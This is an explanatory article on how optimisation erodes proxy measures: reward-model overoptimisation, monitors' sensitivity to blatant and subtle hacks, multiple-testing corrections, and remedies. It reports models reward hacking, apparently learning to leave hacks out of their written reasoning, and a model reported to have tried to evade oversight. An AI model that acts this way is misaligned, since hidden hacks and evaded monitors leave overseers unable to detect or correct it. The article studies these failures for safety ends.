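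The penalty probably caused the 61% fall, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning.

### The same error rates with a different mix

An equivalence test describes how the proxy and the truth vary together in the population sampled. Here that population is the model's own behaviour, which training is meant to change. The proxy can therefore fail even if it works as well as before on every type of case, because training can make the types it handles badly more common.

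Suppose a monitor flags 95% of blatant hacks and 40% of subtle ones, before and after training:

| | Blatant hacks | Subtle hacks | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 890 | 110 | 890 | 89% |
| After training | 430 | 570 | 637 | 64% |

These invented numbers reproduce the fall in Google's run without any change to the monitor. If the monitor must catch at least 80% of hacks, it fails once more than about 27% of them are subtle. Training raises the share of subtle hacks because it penalises blatant ones more than twice as often. The monitor was always weak on subtle hacks, much as an oximeter can be inaccurate for one group of patients, but this barely affected its overall catch rate while those hacks were rare.

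Google's overall percentages also fit another explanation, that the model used the same kinds of hacks but stopped writing about them. To distinguish the two, an analyst would have to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of hack. The analyst could correct for a change in the mix of hacks by reweighting the old results, but if the model has learned to leave hacks out of its reasoning, the old error rates no longer apply.

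### How optimisation spoils a proxy

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model gives one of three answers to a question, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant feature. Only the third answer has that feature, with a score of 1, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Before training, the proxy looks good because its correlation with acceptability is 0.82.

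Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

| λ | Share of the third answer | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first. Strong optimisation moves probability to the rare third answer, which the proxy overrates. By the last row, nearly all the probability is on the first and third answers. The proxy ranks these two in the wrong order, so its correlation with acceptability is close to −1.

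Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The researchers needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

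They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

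The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes the loss from overoptimisation. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak and reduced the loss. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger chatbots gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

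Simple random error cannot explain the fall. If a proxy equals the truth plus independent noise, and the truth and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the chatbot improves less than the proxy suggests but never gets worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that a falling gold score requires a different kind of noise or another kind of failure, such as the overrated third answer in the example.

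### What later experiments added

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible gain is proportional to

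√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. (The full bound also includes a factor for how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.) Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do damage. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy, since doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

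The measured peaks fitted this curve closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, while curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, the researchers could not distinguish √(log M) from log M. They located each peak using the gold score, which a company training on real human preferences does not have.

A proxy score can rise without any rise in the true score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

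The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in several other training methods, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. In the two scaling studies, however, the "truth" was another model's score, which may share some of the proxies' errors.

### Picking the best of twenty proxies

A developer can also optimise against a validation test without training anything, by trying many proxies and keeping one that passes. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true error exactly at the margin, so none deserves a certificate. If the developer tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is

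1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The test limits false certification to 5% for each classifier, but not for the search as a whole. Among 20 equally good candidates, the best result also overstates the truth by 1.87 standard errors on average. With the 400 transcripts, where the standard error was 1.58 points, the best candidate would seem about 3 points further inside the margin than it was.

Repeated testing over time has the same effect. A company that tests a new version every month, each exactly at the margin, has a 46% chance of at least one false certificate within a year. The chance is smaller when the candidates make similar mistakes, as versions of one classifier usually do, or when the company reuses the same transcripts. But if it reuses them, developers who see which transcripts a classifier got wrong can fix those errors without improving it on new transcripts.

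The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each must pass at 0.25%, which raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 2.81 standard errors and slightly more than doubles the sample needed for 80% power. Holm's method, which Aouad and colleagues used to compare their curves, is less strict. It applies the 0.25% level only to the smallest p-value, divides the 5% by 19 for the next, and continues this way until a test fails. Either correction works only if the developer counts every candidate, including those abandoned early.

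### Remedies and their limits

A fresh test set, like the reserved data in the flu vaccine analysis, avoids most of this penalty because the developer tests only the winner on it, at the ordinary 5% level. But the developer can use each fresh set to certify only one choice. If the winner fails, the set is no longer fresh for testing the runner-up.

If training has changed the model's behaviour, correcting for repeated tests or drawing a fresh sample of old transcripts does not help. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of their comparisons to check the proxies, but those comparisons came from a chatbot that had not yet been optimised against the proxies. Accuracy on these comparisons was still informative, because there was weak evidence that equally accurate proxies withstood optimisation equally well. However, it could not be used to predict where the gold score would start to fall. The textbook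 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

Retesting after training addresses the change directly, provided the ground truth does not depend on the proxy. People or separate programs have to examine the solutions themselves to find silent hacks. If the signal's true sensitivity is 89%, a test needs a little over 100 known hacks to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 80%, and a careful model may produce few. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reports that the 2025 position paper asked developers to publish standard tests of how well they can monitor each model's reasoning. It also reports that when OpenAI's Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written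 reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because no benchmark measured it.

A retest can also become a target if a company keeps adjusting its training until the monitor passes. The company is then searching among training runs, just as it could search among 20 classifiers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This could show developers why hacking is becoming subtler, so that they can change the cause instead of trying runs until one passes.

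Google's remedy is to keep the signal out of the training objective, and it cites the accidental run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This removes the direct incentive to hide hacks, but other training can still change the mix of blatant and subtle hacks. Suppose a second monitor, not used in training, catches 90% of blatant hacks and 50% of subtle ones. If training against the first monitor shifts the mix as in the table above, the second monitor's sensitivity falls from 86% to 67%.

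The policy also has a drawback, because a penalty can reduce real hacking. If training removed half of the hacks that the first monitor flags, and no others replaced them, hacks would fall by 44%, while sensitivity would fall only from 89% to 86%. Most developers would accept that trade-off. In Google's run, however, the solutions showed more signs of hacking, so the loss of sensitivity appears to have brought no benefit.

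Limiting optimisation is a compromise. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. It kept the chatbot from going as far past the peak but did not raise the peak. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

Another approach trains the model to disclose its hacks. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from July 2025, describes a method that reduced undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. The change in Google's run was much smaller and in the opposite direction. But the method also trains the signal itself, so developers would need to check solutions for kinds of hacks the model had not learned to disclose.
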